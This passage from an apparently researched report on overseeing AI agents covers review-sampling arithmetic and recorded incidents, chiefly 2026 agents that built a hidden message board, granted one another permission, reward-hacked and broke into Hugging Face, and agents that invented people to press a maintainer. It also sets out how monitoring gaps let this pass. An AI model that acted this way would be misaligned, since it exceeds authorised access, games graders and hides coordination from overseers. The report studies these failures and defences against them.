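However, nobody assigned doctors at random to use AI or do without it, and something else may have changed that winter. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The difference in sex probably did not cause the drop, because the later group had more men, who have more adenomas, and this should have raised the rate. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

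Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure related to the adenoma rate but different from it.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
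|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | not compared here | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Polyp detection did not change significantly in either Norwegian group between the first phase and the last. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The comparable figure in Poland was 0.69. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one is possible.

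The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians did not get worse without AI because they had never relied on it. AI had not helped them find more polyps, and some of them may have paid it little attention.

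AI can also help people learn a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. With so few doctors, differences in talent could account for the result. The evidence suggests that AI can weaken a skill under some conditions, but not that it usually does. The ability to follow the reasoning behind a large piece of software may also fade at a different rate from the ability to spot a growth on a screen, which is a quick visual task.

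### The arithmetic of review

Even an alert and skilled reviewer achieves little without seeing enough of the work. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and people read 2 per cent of them, chosen at random. If the readers recognise 80 per cent of the violations in front of them, they stop

0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016,

or 1.6 per cent of all violations. With perfect attention, the figure would rise only to 2 per cent. Doubling the number of actions they read would double it to 3.2 per cent. The company can truthfully state that people review its agents' work, while more than 98 per cent of violations go through.

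Reading more actions soon takes a lot of time. In the earlier example of a chain of coding agents, a reviewer had to remove 20 per cent of the hacks to stop them multiplying. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the hacks they read would have to read a quarter of all actions, or 2,500 a day. At one minute each, this would take about 42 hours a day.

Random sampling is much better at revealing a common problem than at stopping it. If 100 of the 10,000 actions are violations, the readers have about an 80 per cent chance of catching at least one on the first day. They can then look for the cause, and repairing a faulty test may prevent all the others. But if there is only one violation a day, they will need about two months on average to catch the first, which is far too late if the violation does serious and irreversible harm.

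Risk-based selection concentrates people's attention on the actions most likely to be harmful. Suppose a filter picks out 200 actions a day, and 60 of the 100 violations are among them. With the same amount of reading, the same readers now stop 48 violations instead of fewer than two, but they never see the 40 that the filter misses. If the filter always misses the same kind of violation, the readers may conclude that this kind does not occur. They could guard against this by reading 150 of the flagged actions and 50 that the filter passed. If the violations are spread evenly among the flagged actions, the readers would then stop only about 36 of them a day, but about once every six days they would also catch a violation that the filter had missed.

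Companies already use this kind of selection. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a classifier that reviews only actions not already covered by fixed permissions or a closed-off test environment. It blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7 per cent of conversations that use the classifier lead to an interruption, which saves users a great deal of attention. Cursor's figures do not include how many harmful actions the classifier let through, which is what a supervisor would most want to know.

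AI summaries are meant to cover everything. If a model condenses the day's 10,000 actions into a few pages that mention half of the violations, and people recognise 80 per cent of those, they stop 40 of every 100 violations. On these numbers, even a mediocre summary is much more effective than reading records at random. Summaries help most when each statement links to the original record and the reader checks some of the records, including some for actions the summary left out.

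Without such checks, the reader depends on the summariser for both the facts and their interpretation. The summary may describe a violation as a routine step. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the most experienced radiologists were right roughly 45 per cent of the time when given wrong suggestions. If misleading summaries cut recognition of violations from 80 per cent to that level, people would stop about 22 violations instead of 40. Links to the record don't help if readers only glance at them, as Chanda and colleagues found with physicians when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. Omissions are worse because the reader sees nothing to question. If the summariser is a copy of the model that did the work, it may also overlook the same faults.

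### From one assistant to many agents

Nearly all of these studies paired one person with one AI, so their implications for groups of agents have to be inferred. One reason to expect worse supervision of groups is the number of actions to review. Ten typical coding sessions running at once would produce about 400 actions, and approving them all at ten seconds each would take more than an hour. Agreement among agents could also mislead supervisors, who may treat endorsements from four agents as four independent checks, even though copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

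Researchers could test whether the number of agents affects how many faults a supervisor catches by having people review work with a known number of faults, some supervising one agent and others four or sixteen. More agents might help if one of them points out a fault that the person would have missed.

Much of today's supervision depends on agents stopping to ask questions. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. Agents in a group can settle such a choice among themselves, as some did in Anthropic's experiment with contradictory orders. A supervisor who waits for questions would then not hear about the choice.

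## Recorded cases from trading, pricing and AI agents

Trading programs reacted to one another faster than their supervisors could follow long before language models existed. On 6 May 2010, US share prices dropped sharply within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. The two US market regulators traced this "flash crash" to a program used to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to supply 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and resells within seconds, passed many of the contracts among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

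An automatic safeguard then paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the futures price recovered, but the pause did not cover individual shares, and some kept falling for several more minutes. Researchers still disagree about how much the one large seller mattered. According to the regulators, though, the pause was enough to break the loop in the futures market without anyone first having to understand the cause.

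Petrol prices in Germany rose too slowly to set off any such alarm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studied petrol stations there after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations did not announce when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred the dates from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station changed its prices. Where two stations competed, margins rose by about 28 per cent if both seemed to have adopted the software, starting roughly a year later, but did not rise if only one had. There was no such rise at stations without a local competitor, so better demand forecasting is an unlikely explanation. The delay would fit programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other, but the researchers could not see the programs' rules.

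Neither of these loops needed language or a shared plan. Agents that use language can also ask one another for help, pass on methods and discuss what is allowed, as agents at OpenAI did in 2026.

### A note that became a message board

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot". Three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also examined the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on 7 to 13 July, the week of the attack.

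The episode began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note asking for help in an internal service that supplied software to many agents. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately. The next day, others found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

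| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Started the board during training | |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software service during a security test | After an alert, responders found the board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
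| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion and rebuilt the service, which also erased the board |
| 7–8 July | Started a new board | Staff resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not know |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to the agents; they found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day |

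The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some of which could run for days. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted on the new board to ask for ideas. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

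Most of the attackers were looking for information about how their work would be graded. OpenAI later found that nothing they did at Hugging Face improved their scores.

It is unclear whether the return of the board showed entrenchment. The old messages were gone, yet agents were communicating again about 20 hours after the first of the new tests began. OpenAI says that the agents that rebuilt the board came from a model it had trained while the old one existed, so training may have carried the habit over in the model's weights. But the new agents, like the old ones, had a task they could not do and a service they shared with others, so they may have come up with the same idea independently. Running a version of the model from before May on the same tasks would help to separate these explanations, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

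### How the attack spread

On the morning of 11 July, an agent showed that it could obtain files from Hugging Face's servers. Until then, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board had been taking part in the attack. Within hours, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during this period had joined.

The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted in its reasoning that it had permission to attack only the test program. Another wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

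The agents mostly gave practical reasons for joining, although such remarks suggest conformity. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. According to the labels, 97 sought information about the grader or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping their peers or the group. The researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully, and an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it joined.

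There is better evidence that contact made the agents more capable. Agents reproduced one another's discoveries, took on specialised jobs and continued work that others had started. The founder of the July board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The successor then sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients delegated parts of the work to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

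One harmless habit shows how hard it is to tell whether agents are copying each other or inventing the same thing independently. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without knowing about the first. Several hours after that, a third agent inspected an existing mailbox and wrote that it would follow the new convention. Only the third agent clearly copied another, but someone counting mailboxes would have seen just a smooth rise.

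Agents also began to treat one another as a source of permission. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its users had not asked for this. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first wrote: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" The second agent had no more authority than the first to approve this. In another exchange, an agent said it would take a risky step unless somebody objected, and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

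The same custom sometimes held agents back. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea. OpenAI also quotes agents that read the board and declined to take part, and reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. These balancing influences within the group were far too weak to stop the attack.

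No agent is known to have told a human. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered reporting what others were doing, but none tried. One noted that there was no user to notify. Others regarded reporting as outside their task or took their concerns to the board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* treats the lack of reporting as one of the main findings. The test also had a gap, because it gave agents no obvious way to report a problem.

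### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI names four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

Training had sometimes rewarded the kind of cheating that appeared in July. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on this unreleased research model. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

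The evidence about impossible tasks comes from the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved.

This is what we would expect from Hu and colleagues' experiments, because when no agent can solve a task, there are no honest solutions mixed in with the cheats. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Agents stop once they solve their task, so those with harder tasks tend to work longer, which makes the effects of difficulty and working time hard to separate.

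OpenAI also wanted its models to be persistent and cooperative. It described the research model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", CyberScoop reports. OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and believes that the unauthorised communication began as an extension of this skill. In one of the training runs behind the research model, serious cases of such communication, such as sharing data with agents on other tasks, rose sharply. The overall rate stayed roughly level, so a developer tracking only that rate would have missed the increase.

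The "GO" exchange is OpenAI's main example of a goal passing from one agent to another. OpenAI also describes agents that stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. Training may also have contributed, since a model that has learned to accept work from other agents needs a way to tell which of them are entitled to assign it.

All four explanations come from reviews after the event. OpenAI did not remove one cause at a time and repeat the test, so nobody can say how much each contributed or whether the attack would have happened without any one of them. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not disclose the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues did examine the instructions, and say they made clear that an agent should use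 only the specified flaw.

### Why people did not stop it

People at OpenAI had the information they needed several weeks before the attack. In late May, a team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A month later, responders to a security alert found the board again, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Yet when the software service failed in July, the leaders of the response did not know the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice signs and to act on them.

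The July response was a competent security repair. Staff closed the route the agents had used, revoked their credentials and told the supplier about the flaw. As in a balancing loop, the incident led to a correction, but it only restricted the agents' access and did not address their behaviour. Tests resumed on 7 July with the same kind of agents, many of the same impossible tasks and a rebuilt shared service.

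As in a hidden-profile task, different people held the decisive facts. The observation from May mattered only when combined with the outage in July.

In 2010, the exchange's safeguard reacted automatically to a falling price, whereas OpenAI's response depended on somebody recognising what a few odd messages meant. OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That version came after OpenAI had studied the incident, so the estimate may overstate what monitoring would have achieved in July.

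Even afterwards, people struggled to work out what had happened. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). In six days at OpenAI, they used about $400,000 worth of computing to have AI analysts read the transcripts and write more than a thousand pages of analysis. The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers could not rule out that the AI analysts had deliberately misled them. They checked samples by hand, but said they could not have done a comparable investigation in the time available without AI.

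The counts of messages and agents are more reliable than the account of motives, because they depend less on an AI reader's judgement. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing small parts, so the data contained only a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

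### Coordination in other tests

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a smaller case of agents coordinating across tests that were meant to be separate (*Incident Report*, 2026). AISI had run a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent left public messages inviting other agents with the same challenge to work with it, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these.

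The most serious actions came from an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm. Human review worked as a balancing loop, although AISI says the margin was sometimes narrow.

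This case resembles OpenAI's. The agents had a hard task, some of the usual safety filters were off, and traces of one agent's work stayed where others could find them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so impossible tasks cannot fully explain the misbehavior. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and is still unsure when they understood that they were dealing with real people.

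An earlier study shows a milder kind of persistence. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and access to a shared chat server. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents fail. At one participant's request, two agents began answering each other's messages, each adding a further question. *Agents of Chaos* reports that the conversation lasted at least nine days. The agents designed unrequested rules for coordinating their work, and one set up a background program to check for new messages indefinitely.

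The exchange was long but slow, using about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, over nine days. It took deliberate effort to produce. In a previous attempt, one agent mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, and a conversation that could have gone on indefinitely ended by itself after about six minutes. Before that, an alarmed owner shut down an agent that seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, then learned that a person had been prompting it every few messages. The agents rarely acted on their own initiative and needed detailed instructions from the people who set them up.

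Errors also spread between agents in this study. One agent reported that it had deleted a researcher's secret password, when it had only disabled its own access to the email account that held it. It later described the episode on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Another agent there put the first agent on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password, although the researcher had asked it to keep the password secret and delete the message. Nobody checked what the first agent had said before the second made this more serious claim.

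The researchers wanted to find out which failures were possible, and they say they did not try to estimate how often these occur. Producing a failure once was enough to show that it was possible, however many other attempts did not produce it. The study therefore supports the claim that agents can keep one another busy and pass on mistakes.

### Do failures arrive together, and do persistent groups survive?

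Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that the OpenAI and AISI incidents show why failures among agents may come in bursts. An agent can be dangerous without having a lasting hidden goal. If a particular situation makes one copy of a model misbehave, other copies in the same situation are likely to misbehave too. The copies may persuade one another, or each may respond separately to something in their shared environment, such as a codebase.

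The OpenAI incident fits this description, since almost all the attackers ran on one model and more than 90 per cent of those on the board joined within hours. But copies of a model do not always fail together when they face similar tasks. Only nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action, although those runs used two test networks and their prompts were not all the same, which could have made the copies behave less alike.

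Anderson also raises a problem with the figure of 90 per cent. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents on it may have been unusually willing from the start. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and if there were at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6 per cent of them. If these agents, and no others, would have attacked anyone who might have helped them to pass, with or without encouragement, nearly all of them would have joined in without their peers having any influence on their willingness.

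That extreme case is unlikely to explain the whole incident. The share of agents in the attack rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent on a single morning. A general readiness to cheat does not explain that timing, but the news that an attack worked probably does. In Vaid's experiments, a working method and a sign of permission each increased cheating. Agents on the board received both at once, so we cannot tell from the incident which mattered more. An experiment could separate them by giving similar agents the same technical information, with or without signs that others were using it.

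Because safeguards were reduced, the incident is also limited evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. A hundredfold reduction would leave seven attackers instead of 700, each with far fewer peers to learn from, and the attack might never have formed. But nobody has reported repeating the test with a whole group. Developers also often run their most capable models internally before adding the protections they use for customers, so conditions like those in July are not rare inside AI companies.

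Anderson's most ambitious argument is that when developers disrupt groups of AI agents, whether on purpose or by accident, the groups that survive tend to be the most persistent and the best hidden. Agents with ambitious goals need more help than others, so they have more reason to form these groups, which both agents and researchers have called swarms. Anderson's example of this selection is the board that OpenAI erased without recognising it and that agents then rebuilt.

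Suppose 10 of 1,000 groups are persistent, and each clearance removes 90 per cent of the ordinary groups and half of the persistent ones. After three clearances, about one group of each kind is left. Persistent groups have gone from 1 per cent of the total to more than half, but their number has fallen from ten to about one. The average survivor is therefore worse, although the overall problem is much smaller. The danger returns only if the survivors multiply, in which case most of the new groups would be persistent.

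Selection of this kind therefore requires several groups that differ in persistence, and some way for the survivors to pass that persistence on. The OpenAI case provides little evidence of either. The company cleared one board once, and new agents built the next. No group survived the clearance, and nothing indicates that it made the second group more persistent. Anderson also concedes that the group's goal, passing a test, did not become more ambitious over time.

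The case provides evidence of two ways persistence could be passed on. The first is training, because OpenAI found that unauthorised communication sometimes earned reward, and a rewarded habit can reach every later copy of a model. The grader would select for this habit even if nobody ever cleared a board. The second is through the files agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found files from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator control of the software service. These agents had not been part of the original group and could use the files without having inherited its goals.

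## Countermeasures that have been tested

OpenAI's fix in July 2026 only restricted what its agents could reach. Researchers have also tried to change the behaviour itself, using warnings from other agents, reviews of finished work, reminders in an agent's instructions and limits on what agents can read. Many of these measures reduced the spread of misconduct in short tests. Several were much less effective when agents could still see a bad example, especially one the system had accepted.

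### Warnings from honest agents

In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw the unlabelled code of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, and 61 of 80 agents cheated. When an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, only 12 of 80 cheated. After two such warnings, 2 of 80 did. In a similar experiment, a message from the cheater recommending its method made no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 of 84 without it), perhaps because agents had already learned the method from the code.

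Warnings also reduced cheating in the networks of 256 agents. By the last round, 12 per cent of live agents cheated when the 64 planted honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30 per cent when they stayed silent. But these honest agents made up a quarter of each network, and they warned the others because the experiment required it. In the attack on Hugging Face, a few agents objected on the message board, but none is known to have told a human. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in every case, so including a model like it in a team might provide warnings, but Vaid did not test such a mixed team.

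A warning does much less to prevent cheating once the grader has accepted the cheat. After the same warning in chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 per cent did when it was labelled "accepted". The warning still cut the odds of cheating to about a seventh in the second case. But nearly every agent copies an accepted cheat when nobody objects, so the odds were roughly 30 to 1 without the warning and still more than 4 to 1 with it.

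Vaid varied the label in this experiment but not the timing of the warning, so the importance of timing is an inference. The inference is reasonable because an automatic grader can label work as soon as the tests finish, whereas a teammate that first has to read the code and notice the problem will often be too late.

None of these experiments included false warnings. An agent that wanted its own version of a program to win, like those in Anthropic's experiment with contradictory orders, could use false warnings against honest rivals. Agents that see many false warnings might also start to ignore true ones.

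### Rejected cheats that stay in view

Vaid also tested an AI reviewer that read each submission before labelling it. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, almost always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated themselves. The reviewer and these agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so a model that can recognise cheats when reviewing may still write them when coding.

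Judged by the propagation factor, this reviewer should have been more than good enough to stop cheating from spreading. If it also approved all honest work, it would cut even the factor of 3.40 that Hu and colleagues estimated for Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 0.02. But that calculation assumes that rejected work disappears, and here it stayed in the shared record. If a third of the agents that read a rejected cheat copy it, three readers per cheat are enough to keep the number of cheats steady. Some of the 59 would probably have cheated anyway, so the real number of readers needed is higher. Blocking a bad output protects its intended recipient, but other agents can still copy it unless it is also removed from view.

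Vaid did not test deleting rejected cheats from the record, leaving that to future research. The other tests with an accepted cheat also kept the cheat visible and changed only the information around it.

| Change to the record | Model | Agents that cheated without the change | Agents that cheated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line says that an audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
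| A note admits that the test is faulty | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| A note admits that the test is faulty | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 32% |
| A note admits that the test is faulty | GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 81% |
| A header says that the record is for information only | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 80% |

A note admitting that the test was faulty roughly halved cheating in two models but had a much smaller effect on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the other experiments. A company therefore cannot assume that a correction that works on one model will work on another. Anyone who knows enough to write the note could also repair the test so that honest code passes.

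The header had the least effect, and Shao and colleagues' instruction to treat memories only as reference also helped little. General advice about how to read a record seems less effective than a specific correction.

Removing the agent that caused the problem is not enough either. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI evaluators score CVs that were identical except for signs of the candidate's gender and ethnicity. They instructed one evaluator to push its scores towards stereotypes. The bias spread to the other evaluators and persisted after the researchers removed that evaluator. Every evaluator received the others' scores and reasons after each round, so the bias could remain in the discussion as well as in the agents' new judgements. This is entrenchment in the strict sense, and it resembles what happened in Hu and colleagues'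 chains after the original cheater left.

### Reviewing work before delivery

Hu and colleagues tested whether review reduced cheating in teams where a planner trained to cheat wrote the plan and another model wrote the code. In the version that used fewer resources, the coder reviewed its own work. After each attempt, the researchers asked it whether the code solved the problem or merely passed the tests, and let it rewrite the code before grading. Every coder tested cheated less, but most still cheated on some problems.

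A separate verifier that accepted or rejected each submission blocked most of the cheats. Most verifiers accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the automatic tests. In that case, they also accepted cheats from closed commercial models more often than cheats from open ones. AI reviewers can evidently give too much weight to automated results, much as people do. A team can avoid this at no extra cost by hiding the test result from the reviewer.

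In a fuller version, the verifier's objections went back to the team, which could try again after up to four rejections. Every verifier reduced the number of cheats that reached the end of the process, and several cut it to zero or nearly zero. Hu and colleagues checked solutions by hand and confirmed that these strict verifiers also rejected some genuine ones. Review therefore requires extra attempts and loses some good work, in addition to the cost of running the verifier.

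Losing some legitimate solutions is tolerable if the only aim is to stop cheating from spreading. If a verifier released 10 per cent of the cheats and 80 per cent of the other passing solutions, the propagation factor would fall from 3.40 to about 0.43 (3.40 × 0.10/0.80). That is below 1, so cheating would decline. If seeing the test result made the same verifier release 30 per cent of the cheats, the factor would be about 1.28 and cheating would grow again.

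Those release rates are invented. Hu and colleagues derived the condition under which a verifier stops the spread, but they tested verifiers only on single jobs, not in a chain where each agent learns from the previous agent's accepted work. They also note that a verifier's feedback may change how often agents cheat and how often they succeed honestly, so both rates would need to be remeasured with the verifier in place.

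### Reminders, traits and "vaccines"

To keep agents following their instructions, Chang and colleagues repeated the instructions before every turn in their three-player games with a malicious opponent. This often made the agents' answers to personality questions worse. Llama 3.3 70B's score for Machiavellianism rose by 45 percentage points with the repeated instructions, compared with 36 without any intervention. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose by 38 points, compared with 25.

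Their alternative, called steering with implicit traits, starts with a questionnaire that the model answers before the game. A trait counts as part of the model's character if the model endorses statements expressing it at least 85 per cent of the time. During the game, the researchers repeated the instructions together with a statement expressing one of those traits, such as the importance of treating people kindly. The rise in Machiavellianism shrank to 4 points for Llama and disappeared for DeepSeek. Across ten traits and four models, the method did better than repetition alone in 33 of 40 cases. It did not seem to make the agents less successful in the games, since with three of the four models they won more often than agents given only repeated instructions.

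Two features of the design may make the method look better than it is. First, the repeated instructions began by calling the agent "a competitive game player", so repeating them may have made it more competitive. Repeating a rule against cheating could have a different effect. Second, the trait statements came from the same collection of questions used to measure the result. A model that has just read that it values kindness may then agree with similar statements without treating its opponents any better. The method also can only preserve the character a model starts with, including any bad traits.

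Specific warnings have worked better against ideologies and instructions that spread between agents. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, a short warning stopped nearly all transmission, and the warned agent often persuaded the carrier to delete the message from its files. But if most agents in a network already carry a message, the researchers expect that people would have to reset most of them at once, because the remaining carriers could spread it again.

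"Vaccination" gives an agent a false memory of having handled a harmful request well. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a test by Peigné and colleagues in a simulated chemical laboratory run by seven agents, one of which an attacker had compromised. The laboratory avoided an explosion in 76.7 per cent of runs without vaccination, 83.3 per cent with a memory of refusing a malicious request, and 90.0 per cent with a memory of also warning colleagues. The agents still accepted unusual but harmless requests roughly 87 per cent of the time, about as often as before. The three success rates would fit as few as 30 runs per condition (23, 25 and 27 successes), in which case chance could easily explain the difference. The test also began with an attacker's prompt, so it provides little evidence about habits that agents pick up from ordinary work.

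Well-meant safety instructions can backfire in a group. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) gave some or all of the agents in a group an explicit duty to protect others and compared the results across 16 languages. In Japanese, agents with this duty talked more about group harmony and put more pressure on others to conform than agents without it. When every agent had the duty, words about the group outnumbered words about individuals by about 180 to 1. Word counts don't show what agents would do in a job, but the result is a reason to test a safety instruction in the language and group where it will be used.

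None of these studies trained a model specifically to resist its peers. Claude Opus 5 copied far less than Opus 4.7 in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but the two versions differ in too many ways to tell which change during development helped.

### Mixed models, sparser networks and less memory

Copies of one model tend to fail together, so Ganesh and colleagues tested teams that mixed models from different developers. They found no noticeable benefit in coding, hiring or the review of scientific papers. Working in teams reduced the overall rate of security flaws in code but made particular flaws more common. Mixed teams had the same problem because different models often share blind spots. Rerunning the same team with different random seeds changed its answers superficially but did not remove the shared failures.

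*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that groups of agents led by an authority produced a wider variety of ideas when they ran on different models than when they ran on one, although the study tested each group structure on only five topics. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a group can propose more varied ideas and still overlook the same flaw. For oversight, that shared failure matters more than the variety of ideas. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that groups running on different models took longer to agree, which gives a dissenter more time, but that a central agent combining the others' answers sided more often with agents running on its own model.

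Adding evaluators may work by diluting each one's influence. In *Contagion Networks* (2026), replacing a single AI evaluator with a committee of three reduced the spread of the evaluators' preferences to other agents by about 69 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 55 to 83). Diversity cannot explain this, because the evaluators' preferences were almost identical. The reduction is close to the two-thirds expected if each evaluator had a third of the influence. A committee requires three evaluations instead of one, and averaging would not remove a preference that all three share.

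Sparser networks give errors fewer routes but also leave agents with fewer opinions to compare. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, put the two effects into one model. Let k be the number of links each agent has, τ the average exposure that a mistaken agent causes along each link before someone corrects it, and q the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error. A new error then multiplies by

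R = qτk.

In the paper's example, 32 agents are each right 65 per cent of the time. Each needs to hear from 16 others for a majority vote to be right 90 per cent of the time. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, R is 0.64 at 16 links and stays below 1 up to 24 links, so several networks are both accurate and safe. If q is 2/3, R is already 1.28 at 16 links, and no network meets both requirements. The calculation assumes that agents make independent mistakes. If the agents are copies of one AI model, each extra opinion adds less accuracy, so there may be fewer acceptable networks or none.

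Niu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with six agents running Grok 4.3, one of which started with a false claim. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted the claim directly from it when each agent had two links, 1.33 when each had four and 1.67 when each had five. In each setup, a third of the exposed neighbours adopted it, so extra links increased adoption only by exposing more agents. In the 12 tasks the researchers followed to the end, the claim reached 20 per cent of the other agents when each agent had two links and 33 per cent when each had four or five.

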